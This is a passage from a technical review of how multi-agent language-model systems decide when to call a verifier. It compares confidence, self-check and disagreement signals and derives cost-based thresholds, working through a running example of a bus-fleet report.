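The self-check was the best signal for Phi-2 and both Qwen models on the science questions, but it was not the best for any model on TruthfulQA. With TinyLlama, a trigger that used it would have checked right answers before wrong ones. Changing the self-check's opening sentence raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests that the self-check may detect fragile reasoning but miss fluent falsehoods that the model treats as true, though the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

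Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. But DeepSeek and TinyLlama each got only 28% of the science questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model learned to reason at length before answering, and this set-up didn't let it, so its low scores may be a poor guide to how it would check its own work in normal use.

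Qwen2.5-7B had the best AUROC, 0.886. Out of 1,000 of its science answers, 398 would be wrong. If a trigger sent the 200 least confident answers to a verifier, about 181 of them would be wrong, but 217 errors (54%) would go unchecked. If it sent the 500 least confident, about 60 errors (15%) would go unchecked. On TruthfulQA, checking half of the answers would leave 37% of the errors.

That 0.886 may also overstate how well the self-check works. The average-probability rule chose the answers being checked, and the model might never have given some of them if asked directly. The sum had a lower AUROC but left fewer errors among the 80% most confident answers, 23.5% against 27.1%. Both results are possible because Phalod tested the sum on the answers the sum had selected, which were probably right more often. The extra call is therefore hard to justify for an operator with access to token probabilities,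 unless a test on their own task supports it.

Better ranking did not mean better calibration either. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's self-check ranked answers better than the average did, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.239 against 0.166. The average ranked answers barely better than chance.

### Confidence as a trigger for debate

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, built a system around a confidence trigger. A leader agent first solves the problem alone. The trigger uses only the tokens of the final answer, and fires if the lowest token probability is below one threshold or the highest entropy is above another. Otherwise, the system keeps the leader's answer.

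When the trigger fires, a second agent criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. The system measures the leader's confidence again and stops if it is high enough. Otherwise another agent gives hints, and after that an "expert" agent explains what the leader is missing. Only one helper responds at a time, and none may give the answer. All the agents in a run use the same model with different prompts.

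Yoa and colleagues pooled 2,000 answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from two runs each of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. They found that 85.5% of answers were correct when the lowest token probability was at least 0.99, compared with 50.9% when it was below 0.50. Accuracy fell to 30.4% when the highest entropy was above 1.0. The signal therefore helps identify wrong answers, but about one in seven answers in the group with the highest token probabilities was still wrong. A trigger based on this signal would not check those wrong answers unless their entropy was high.

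One likely reason is that the system measures confidence after the leader has written out its reasoning. If an early step is wrong, the last line may still follow from it with near certainty, as the analysis agent's 70% did.

The pooled figures give a rough estimate of how many errors the trigger misses. At a probability threshold of 0.80, it fired on 113 of 500 problems (22.6%) with GPT-4.1-mini. The model alone gets about 135 wrong, so at least about 22 errors would go unchecked even if every checked answer were wrong. If the other 387 answers are wrong as often as the most confident group, about 56 errors, or 42% of the total, go unchecked. The true number is probably higher, since some of those answers have confidence between 0.80 and 0.99.

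The main comparison tested the triggered system against a single answer, a majority vote over seven answers, and a debate in which three agents always talk for two rounds. Each cell shows accuracy and average tokens per problem.

| Test and model | Single answer | Vote of seven | Constant debate | Triggered debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
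| MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| Hardest MATH problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7% (1,000) | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) | 57.1% (1,800) |
| Hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |
| GSM-Symbolic, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.4% (400) | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) | 93.4% (400) |
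| GSM-Symbolic, GPT-4.1-mini | 94.4% (300) | 94.8% (2,400) | 93.2% (5,900) | 94.8% (500) |

Triggered debate consistently used about a tenth as many tokens as constant debate and was at least as accurate in every row. Its lead over the vote of seven is mostly small. On MATH-500 with Gemini, the lead is 0.8 points, or four problems. Three further runs with the helpers in random order averaged 86.9%. With Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 25.7% for a single answer to 32.9%, but the trigger fired more often and the system used about 4.6 times as many tokens as the single agent.

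Oddly, GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the mixed set. The leader's prompt required a plain number, but some MATH problems have formulas as answers, so some of the "errors" on MATH-500 may be correct answers in the wrong format. If so, the 85.5% figure understates how often confident answers were right.

Sending more problems to debate improved accuracy only slightly. With GPT-4.1-mini, raising the probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 doubled the share of problems debated, from 21.4% to 42.8%, and increased tokens from 1,800 to 3,100. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.1%. At 0.95, the highest setting, the system sent 214 problems to debate but got only about ten more right than the single agent. Yoa and colleagues describe cases in which a helper found the flaw and the leader acknowledged it but still couldn't work out the correct answer.

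They also defend leaving confident errors unchecked. They argue that a confident leader tends to keep its answer when criticized, and that helpers built on the same model tend to share its blind spots, so a forced debate would mostly confirm the mistake. This is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it. The argument also applies only to this particular verifier, because a program that recomputed the answer would not share the leader's blind spots.

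### Confidence over a long run

These results all concern single answers. An agent that searches, reads and acts over many steps produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of its actions and their outcomes. Confidence in one step is a poor predictor of whether the whole task will succeed. Small error rates add up over many steps, as they do along a chain of agents. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a run of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no error.

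Multiplying confidences can also mislead, because steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, both decided by the same coin toss. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25. But if both steps succeed on heads, the chance that both succeed is 0.5, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. The only safe conclusion is an upper limit on the chance that every step is right. If the research agent's 0.62 is calibrated and no later agent repairs its mistakes, the chance that the whole report is right can't exceed 0.62, however sure the other two agents are.

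Multiplying confidences also magnifies ordinary overconfidence. When Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions, calibration error rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 for single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the chain.

They then asked agents at every step to rate numerically their confidence in the current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. The agents were tested on HotpotQA, where they searched for facts to answer 300 questions in at most six steps each, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household where they had up to 50 steps to complete a chore. The gaps below are the average estimate of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

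| Test and model | Tasks completed | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Overconfidence grew in all four, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 measurements. This is partly because successful runs end early, so the runs still going at step 45 are mostly failures, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough to match. A trigger with one fixed threshold would therefore fire too rarely late in a run. An average over all steps can hide the late overconfidence. For Qwen2.5-32B, a standard correction reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

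The step number alone was often a better warning of failure than the agent's own estimate. On ALFWorld, a predictor using only the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, against 0.533 for the agent's estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.768 against 0.293, so that agent tended to be more optimistic in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps, Gemini's estimate ranked runs better than the step number did, while the two were close for Qwen2.5-32B. A step counter needs no access to the model and almost no computation, so a stated estimate should outperform it before an operator builds a trigger around that estimate.

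ALFWorld also has a built-in expert planner, which Lin and colleagues used to find the first step that moved an agent further from its goal. In runs with such a step, it came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Only 10% of those runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. At that step, the agents' average confidence in the action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, both above the 0.80 threshold from the bus example.

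## Is disagreement between answers or agents a better signal?

An agent that is 0.86 confident in a wrong step might still choose a different step on a second attempt. Disagreement triggers rely on such changes. The system collects several answers to the same question, either from one model asked repeatedly or from different models, and calls the verifier when they conflict. It can also compare the individual claims in several agents' reasoning to find where they diverge, as well as whether their final answers differ.

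### Repeated answers from one model

*Self-consistency* is the extent to which a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Comparing answers word for word would exaggerate disagreement, since "2,400 buses are electric" and "the fleet has 2,400 electric buses" mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread across the groups. A language model judges whether two answers *entail* each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. If they do, they belong to the same group.

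The simplest version of semantic entropy, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, needs only the share pₖ of answers in each group:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose the system asks the research agent ten times for the number of electric buses. Six answers give 4,200, three give 2,400 and one gives 2,040.

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

*HalluScan* divides the entropy by its maximum, log 10, which gives a score of 0.39. Ten rewordings of "4,200" would score zero, whereas an entropy based on exact wording would count them as ten different answers.

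Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, so it needs access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers works about as well. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable by itself because small changes to a model can shift its answer probabilities considerably. This problem applies most directly to the weighted version.

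The grouping can also go wrong. When one model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Two swapped digits may be an error of this kind. But if the agent makes the same mistake every time, the entropy is zero and the trigger doesn't fire.

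Longer messages need an extra step, because two attempts at a paragraph may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true, but the number of calls grows with the number of claims.

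### A second model for the doubtful cases

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, trained a neural network to predict hallucinations from the entailment scores between pairs of a model's repeated answers. They used the network's performance to estimate the limit of what those scores can detect. The best existing formulas did almost as well, so a better formula would probably help little. Adding answers from a second model raised the estimated limit, even when the second model was weaker than the first.

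Their two-stage method consults the second model only when the first model's answers are inconclusive. The system samples ten answers from the first model and scores every pair from 0 to 1 for entailment. The distance is 1 minus the average score. If it is below a low threshold, the system accepts the original answer, and if it is above a high threshold, the system labels the answer a hallucination. If the distance is between the two thresholds, the system samples ten answers from the second model, calculates the average distance between the two sets, and uses a third threshold to decide.

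In the bus example, suppose a pair scores 1 if both answers give the same number and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the distance is 0.54. This falls between two invented thresholds, 0.20 and 0.70, so the system calls the second model. If all ten of that model's answers give 2,400, they match three in ten of the research agent's answers, and the distance between the sets is 0.70. This is above a third threshold of 0.50, so the system flags the message.

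But it would also flag the message if the research agent had happened to send the correct figure, 2,400. The method compares sampled answers to the question with each other and does not use the message itself, so it measures how reliably the two models answer that question.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of open models, including Llama-2-13B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B, on three sets of short factual questions. This table shows the share of questions the system had to send to the second model, Llama-3-70B, to keep part of the AUROC improvement from sending all of them.

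| Improvement kept | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

The full improvement was about 0.10 on the first two sets and 0.07 on the third. Skipping 13.5% to 28% of the calls therefore lowered AUROC by about 0.005 or less, and skipping a little over half lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03.

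Xue and colleagues describe this as high performance at very low cost, which seems generous. Keeping 95% of the improvement still took between 72% and 86.5% of the calls when the doubtful questions were chosen, compared with 95% if the improvement had risen in proportion to the number of calls. AUROC also doesn't show how many errors the trigger missed.

When the second model was weaker than the first, detection improved with more calls to it up to a point, then got worse. A weak verifier can therefore help on doubtful answers but do harm if it influences every decision.

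### Conflicts between specific claims

Comparing final answers can show that two agents disagree about the electric share of the fleet, but not whether the cause is the count, the total or the division. *Co-Sight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for the conflicting step. It gives the same task to several "expert" agents, which use the same model but with different amounts of randomness in their answers. Each expert divides the task into steps and reports a result and a confidence level for each.

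A separate verifying agent first removes results that break a fixed rule, such as those with a wrong unit, along with anything derived from them. It then marks results that enough experts share as *anchors* and treats them as verified. It tests the remaining disputed results, for instance by checking constraints or repeating the work with another tool, until its budget runs out. It builds the final answer from the anchors and the test results.

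Suppose three experts agree that the fleet has 6,000 buses, but two report that 4,200 are electric and one reports 2,400. If all three must agree on a figure for it to become an anchor, only 6,000 qualifies, and the verifying agent can open the table to check the number of electric buses. If two experts are enough, 4,200 also becomes an anchor without being tested. The verifying agent would still test 2,400, but the published algorithm has no step that removes an anchor, so both figures could reach the final stage.

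Co-Sight also keeps a shared record that separates retrieved facts from assumptions and stores each fact's source. For the bus report, this record would preserve the link to the transport table, which is lost in the chain of messages.

The system scored 84.4% on GAIA, a test of research tasks that require tools, one point above the next-best system in the comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from over 100 fields, it scored 35.5%, against 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it used. These results compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of testing disputed claims.

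A comparison on Chinese-SimpleQA, a set of 3,000 short factual questions, is more informative because every method used the same model and sampling settings. The "single-step verifier" reads the experts' work and writes an answer without going through Co-Sight's four stages.

| Method | 1 expert | 2 experts | 3 experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
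| Single-step verifier | 86.7% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Co-Sight's conflict testing | 88.3% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| At least one expert is right | 85.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 94.5% |

Conflict testing beat majority voting by 6.0 points with four experts and by 3.3 points with only one. About half of its advantage therefore doesn't depend on disagreement between experts, although the single expert's own attempts may have conflicted with each other.

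Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system in tests with two experts. The baseline scored 82.6%. Adding the record of facts alone raised this by 2.4 points, conflict testing alone by 6.2, and both together by 8.6. They credit the result to synergy between the two parts, but the separate gains add up to exactly 8.6, so neither part seems to have made the other more effective.

Replacing conflict testing with the single-step verifier lowered the score by 3.5 points according to the table of these tests, and by 3.0 according to the text. The comparison above implies a difference of 2.3 points. Conflict testing was better by all three figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

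### Disagreement combined with confidence

Two agents can disagree while one is nearly certain and the other is guessing, which a plain count of differing answers ignores. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, use the scores of three judges to choose each step in a model's reasoning about an image. The judges assess whether the image supports the step, whether the step follows logically, and whether it stays on the question. The system then moves their scores closer together:

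adjusted score = (average of the other judges' adjusted scores + λ × own score) / (1 + λ)

A higher λ keeps a judge closer to its original score. Sinha and colleagues gave the visual judge the highest λ, 1.5, because they trusted it most on visual tasks. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 become 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. Their average is 0.71, and their *dispersion*, or spread around that average, is 0.11. The system rejects the step because the dispersion is above its limit of 0.10. Three scores of 0.7 would have almost the same average, but the step would pass.

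Disagreement doesn't save any checks in VERDICT, because all three judges score every candidate step before the system calculates how much they disagree. It affects only which step the model continues with.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, combine the confidence of two agents in a single number. Each agent answers, reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The system keeps an agent's second answer only if its confidence rose by enough. If the two remaining answers agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, the simplest combined confidence is

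c = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If they disagree, the system picks the more confident answer, here the one with c₁, and calculates

c = c₁(1 − c₂) / (c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁))

Suppose the research agent reports its bus count with a confidence of 0.62 and a second agent reports a count with a confidence of 0.80. If they agree, the combined confidence is 0.87. If they disagree, the system takes the second agent's figure with a confidence of 0.71.

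Both formulas assume that the agents provide independent evidence, which is unlikely after they have read each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on separate data. The fitted discount was less than 1 for 118 of the 120 settings, and its median was 0.65. At that median, the confidence when the two agents agree drops from 0.87 to 0.77, so a threshold of 0.80 would send the count to the verifier.

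### What disagreement costs before it saves a check

Token probabilities come with the answer, but measuring disagreement requires additional answers. In the invented system of 200 messages, the trigger saves 144 verifier calls. If it needs ten extra answers per message, the agents must write 2,000 more answers, so the trigger reduces costs only if a verifier call costs more than about 14 times as much as an answer. With three extra answers per message, the call must cost more than about four times as much. Xue and colleagues cite earlier research in which detection improved little beyond three to five samples, so the ten they use may be more than an operator needs.

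A larger verifier makes the trigger easier to justify, but sampling the answers can still take a lot of computation. Xue and colleagues estimate that computation grows in proportion to model size, so ten answers from a model with 7 billion parameters would take as much computation as one answer from a model with 70 billion. An operator could therefore check every message once with the larger model, using no more computation than the sampling alone.

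In the two-stage method, the larger model also writes ten answers per check, which take as much compute as 100 from the smaller model. Checking every question takes the equivalent of 111 small-model answers per question, including the original answer and the smaller model's ten samples. Checking 72% of questions takes 83 on average, so a 28% cut in verifier use reduces total compute by 25%. If both models are the same size, the total falls by only 13%. These figures exclude the compute used by the model that compares meanings.

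*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy without repeated sampling during use, though training the probe still requires sampled answers.

If several agents already work on the same task, comparing their answers takes little extra computation. Zhang and colleagues argue that the amount of checking in Co-Sight depends on the number of disputed steps, not the full length of the reasoning, but they don't report measurements of the saving. The experts have to run in either case. In VERDICT, generating three candidate steps takes three times as long as generating one, and the nine judgments bring the total to 3.8 times the original running time.

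The agents in the bus report do different jobs, so they don't produce competing answers. To get a disagreement signal on the count, the operator would have to run repeated readings or add a second research agent.

### Which signal works better on which task

The evidence for disagreement as a signal is strongest on short factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues compared signals across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording, 0.698 for the model's judgment of its own answer and 0.687 for a trained probe. Only the probe needs just one answer, because the model also saw alternative answers before judging its own.

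The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are all old now. Self-judgment seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

Elahi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks with 14 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared constant debate, debate only when two agents disagreed, and the agents' combined confidence. The agents stated their own confidence. The first three columns of figures below give the change in F1, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The last three give the change in *AUARC*, the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system discards the least confident ones. All changes are in percentage points relative to the better single agent.

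| Task | F1: constant debate | F1: debate on disagreement | F1: combined confidence | AUARC: constant debate | AUARC: debate on disagreement | AUARC: combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | −4.82 | −0.16 | +0.50 | −1.54 | +2.49 | +7.59 |
| Stance of a text (VAST) | −6.02 | −2.21 | −0.57 | −2.16 | +0.85 | +7.79 |
| Stance of a text (EZStance) | −8.20 | −0.64 | −0.92 | −5.10 | +1.58 | +2.71 |
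| Hate speech (HatEval) | −3.25 | +4.81 | +3.40 | −8.44 | +1.27 | +1.41 |
| College-level subjects (MMLU) | +4.37 | +3.14 | +3.44 | +8.36 | +2.14 | +3.98 |

The two debate policies differ only on questions where the agents initially agreed. On hate speech, debating those questions lowered F1 by about 8 points, which suggests that debate changed many correct answers to wrong ones. On college-level subjects, it raised F1 by 1.2 points, so debate must have corrected some errors that both agents had made. Agreement was therefore a good reason to skip debate on the labeling tasks but a weaker one on academic questions.

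Combined confidence ranked answers better than debate on disagreement in all five rows, though only barely on hate speech, but it was more accurate in only three. It also requires both agents to answer every question twice, while debate on disagreement skips the second round when they agree.

On visual reasoning, how a system measures disagreement seems to matter more than whether it uses disagreement at all. Sinha and colleagues applied several rules to the same judges' scores, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B both to reason and to judge. Choosing the step with the highest average score gave 68.7% accuracy over six tests. Rejecting high-variance steps before choosing reduced accuracy on every test, and to 67.7% overall. Using VERDICT's adjusted scores instead gave 70.2%.

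That gain depends on knowing which judge to trust. On one spatial test, swapping the λ values of the visual and contextual judges reduced accuracy to 57.3%, below the 58.3% from a plain average. Dispersion would also make a fairly weak trigger. Its AUROC for predicting wrong final answers was 0.65 and 0.66 on two spatial tests, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 for raw variance.

Voting on complete answers gave mixed results even within visual tasks. A majority vote over three attempts improved accuracy on all three spatial tests but reduced it from 81.5% to 74.6% on science diagrams. Average accuracy over all six tests was 64.6% with voting and 66.3% with a single attempt.

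For mathematics, the results of Yoa and colleagues favor single-answer confidence on token use, since their triggered debate at least matched a vote of seven answers with about a fifth of the tokens. But they compared two complete systems, so the results don't show whether disagreement among the seven answers would have identified more of the errors.

Co-Sight's results support testing disputed claims in long research tasks like the bus report, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare this approach with a trigger based on the experts' confidence.

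## How uncertain must a message be before a check is worth its cost?

The system can score each message for confidence and for disagreement, but the operator still has to set the threshold for running a check. The right threshold depends on how many resources a check uses, how good the verifier is and how much harm an error does.

### A rule from expected costs

The following rule is derived from expected costs and is not a published result. Let p be the probability that a message is wrong, c the cost of a check, and L the loss from an error that gets through. The verifier repairs a share s of the wrong messages it checks and damages a share f of the correct ones, with a loss of D for each damaged message.

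If the system passes the message on unchecked, its expected loss is pL. If it checks, it pays c, still suffers from the errors the verifier fails to repair, and sometimes suffers a harmful flip:

expected cost of checking = c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fD

The check is worthwhile when this is less than pL, which rearranges to

p > (c + fD) / (sL + fD)

Losses are easiest to measure in units of one check, so c is 1. Suppose s is 0.8, f is 0.05, D is 20 and L is 40. The threshold is then 2/33, or about 6%, so the system should check any message with a calibrated confidence below 0.94. If L is only 10, the threshold rises to 2/9, or about 22%, and the system should check only messages below 0.78. The research agent's bus figure, with a confidence of 0.62, is worth checking in both cases. If c is greater than sL, no message is worth checking, because a check would lose more than it saves on average,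 even on a message that is certainly wrong.

In many systems, a damaged message does as much harm as any other false message, so D equals L. The threshold then never falls below f / (s + f), which is 5.9% for the same verifier, however large the loss. Among 1,000 messages that each have a 3% chance of being wrong, this verifier would repair 24 errors and damage nearly 50 correct messages.

Harmful flips can therefore matter more than the price of a call. Suppose a call costs one cent and an error costs one dollar, so L is 100. A verifier that never makes harmful flips is worth calling once the chance of error exceeds 1.25%. With a 5% flip rate and D equal to L, that threshold rises to 7.1%. Making the calls free would lower it only to 5.9%.

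*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) proposes setting L in dollars as a "price of error", with separate prices for delay and for declining to answer. It concludes that when models automate meaningful human tasks, accuracy probably matters more than the cost of running the model. L can also differ between messages in one system, partly because later agents reuse only some of the figures.

A single confidence threshold ignores those differences. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Value of Information*, in a related setting where an agent decides whether to ask its user a question. Their agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision and asks only if that gain outweighs the burden on the user. They tested it on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to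 1.36 points of utility when that burden was high.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) covers a simpler case in which checks are never wrong. One of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and each look inside a box multiplies the final reward by γ. The paper's rule is to guess once the most likely box has a probability above γ, so if γ is 0.9, the agent keeps checking until its confidence exceeds 0.9. This rule is optimal for two boxes. With more boxes, a look may rule out one box without revealing which of the others holds the prize, so checking is slightly less valuable than the rule assumes.

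The same reasoning applies to the choice between a cheap verifier and a better one. In the chain model of Anand and Singh, with agents adding new errors at rate g, the better check is worth its extra cost if that cost is no more than

L × (1 − g) × (share of inputs corrupted) × (increase in the share of errors caught)

Suppose g is 0.05, L is 40, and a better check catches 80% of inherited errors instead of 50%. With the weaker check, 9.5% of messages are corrupted in the long run, so the one-step formula gives the upgrade a value of 1.09 per message. But using the better check throughout the chain also gives every later agent cleaner inputs, which lowers the long-run share to 6.2% and brings the full gain to 1.34 per message. An upgrade that costs an extra 1.2 per message would therefore fail the one-step test even though its full gain exceeds its cost. For this reason, Anand and Singh warn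 against using the one-step formula when a change affects the whole chain.

### The rule applied to 1,000 messages

In a hypothetical system, 100 of 1,000 messages are wrong. The trigger fires on 70% of the wrong messages and 15% of the correct ones. As before, the verifier repairs 80% of the wrong messages it checks and damages 5% of the correct ones.

The verifier checks 205 messages, of which 70 are wrong and 135 are correct. It repairs 56 of the wrong messages and misses 14. Another 30 errors never set off the trigger, so 44 remain. The verifier also damages about 7 of the 135 correct messages. In the last two columns of this table, each check counts as 1 and each damaged message as 20.

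| Policy | Checks | Errors left | Correct messages damaged | Total cost, L = 40 | Total cost, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 20 | 45 | 2,700 | 2,100 |
| Check on a signal | 205 | 44 | about 7 | 2,100 | 780 |

The rule gives the same result without the totals. The error rate is 34% among messages that set off the trigger, which is above both thresholds, and 3.8% among the other 795, which is below both. Checking those 795 as well would be worthwhile only if L were above 65.

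As in the 200-message system, much of the trigger's advantage comes from causing fewer harmful flips. If the verifier caused none, checking everything would have a lower total than the trigger whenever L was above about 33. At L = 40, the totals would be 1,800 for checking everything and 1,965 for the trigger. An operator therefore needs to measure the flip rate before choosing between the two policies.

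This version of the calculation requires only the share of wrong messages on each side of the threshold, not calibrated confidence. The 34% for checked messages is easy to estimate from the verifier's results, but the 3.8% for unchecked messages is harder because the system never verifies them.

Many operators will instead choose a threshold by trial. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. A small model based on Qwen3.5-4B scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is below the threshold, the agent generates alternatives and a verifier picks one. Zou and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 in four versions of the system, on 202 software-repair tasks with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent. The higher threshold roughly doubled the share of steps checked, from 5–6% to 10–14%. The share of tasks solved changed by −1.0 to +1.3 points, which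 ordinary variation between runs could produce.

On all 500 test tasks, the best version checked 3.4% of steps and raised the success rate from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 9% higher cost. Those tasks include the 202 used for tuning, which may inflate the result, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained a similar 1.7 points with the threshold fixed at 0.2 and no tuning of its own. The cost figure leaves out the small model that scores every step. That expense doesn't affect which messages are worth checking, but it does affect whether the trigger is worth using.

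An agent could also decide for itself whether a check is worth running. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave five models 74 scenarios in which they could pay for a test before relying on an imperfect source. Testing was the best choice in 42 of them and a waste in the other 32.

| Model | Needless tests (out of 32) | Correct tests (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 36 |
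| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 38 |

Four of the five models tested too often. This can make little difference, as in one scenario where the needless test raised the expected cost only from 10.01 to 10.26. But because the models differ so much, a rule in ordinary code is the safer way to decide when to call the verifier.

### Accept, check or reject

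A system that can ask for another answer, or leave a claim out, has the further option of rejecting a message without checking it. Kiyani and colleagues derive the best policy when all three options are available. Their weak check gives each response a score W, which they assume is calibrated. The policy minimizes

share of responses sent to the strong check
+ l₁ × share of wrong responses accepted unchecked
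+ l₂ × share of correct responses rejected unchecked

Here l₁ and l₂ are penalties, and a₀ and a₁ are the shares of all responses that are wrong and correct, respectively. Because l₁ applies to a share of only the wrong responses, the penalty for each wrong response the system accepts is l₁/a₀ strong checks, and the penalty for each correct response it rejects is l₂/a₁.

For a response with score W, the strong check costs 1. Accepting costs l₁/a₀ times the chance that the response is wrong, and rejecting costs l₂/a₁ times the chance that it is right. The best policy takes the cheapest option each time, so its average cost is

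V = E[min{1, (l₁/a₀)(1 − W), (l₂/a₁)W}]

where E is the average over all responses. Accepting is cheaper than checking when W is above 1 − a₀/l₁, and rejecting is cheaper than checking when W is below a₁/l₂. These are the two thresholds, and the system sends everything between them to the strong check.

Suppose 10% of responses are wrong, l₁ is 4 and l₂ is 18. Accepting a wrong response is then as bad as running 40 checks, and rejecting a correct one is as bad as running 20. The system therefore accepts responses that score above 0.975 and rejects those that score below 0.05.

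| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 39.2 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.40 | 24 | 8 | 1 | Check |
| 0.95 | 2 | 19 | 1 | Check |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 19.8 | 1 | Accept |

The middle region disappears when the lower threshold exceeds the upper one. For example, if each kind of mistake costs only 1.5 times as much as a strong check, the formulas give 0.67 for the lower threshold and 0.33 for the upper. The system then never runs a strong check; it accepts scores above 0.5 and rejects the rest. Kiyani and colleagues derive thresholds only for cases where a middle region exists, but comparing the same costs gives this single boundary.

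The value formula can also be used to calculate how much a weak check saves when its scores are sharper, meaning closer to 0 or 1. If a calibrated weak check gives every response a score of 0.90, the lowest-cost option is always to call the strong check, at a cost of 1 per response. Another calibrated weak check could give 0.99 to 91% of the responses and 0.02 to the other 9%, which also averages 0.90. The cost then drops to 0.4 per response, and the system never needs the strong check.

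All of this assumes that the strong check is never wrong. The upper threshold of 0.975 comes from applying the basic rule to a perfect verifier when L is 40. For the imperfect verifier above, the rule gave 0.94. A system that treats that verifier as perfect therefore also checks messages with confidence between 0.94 and 0.975, where checking is not worthwhile on average.

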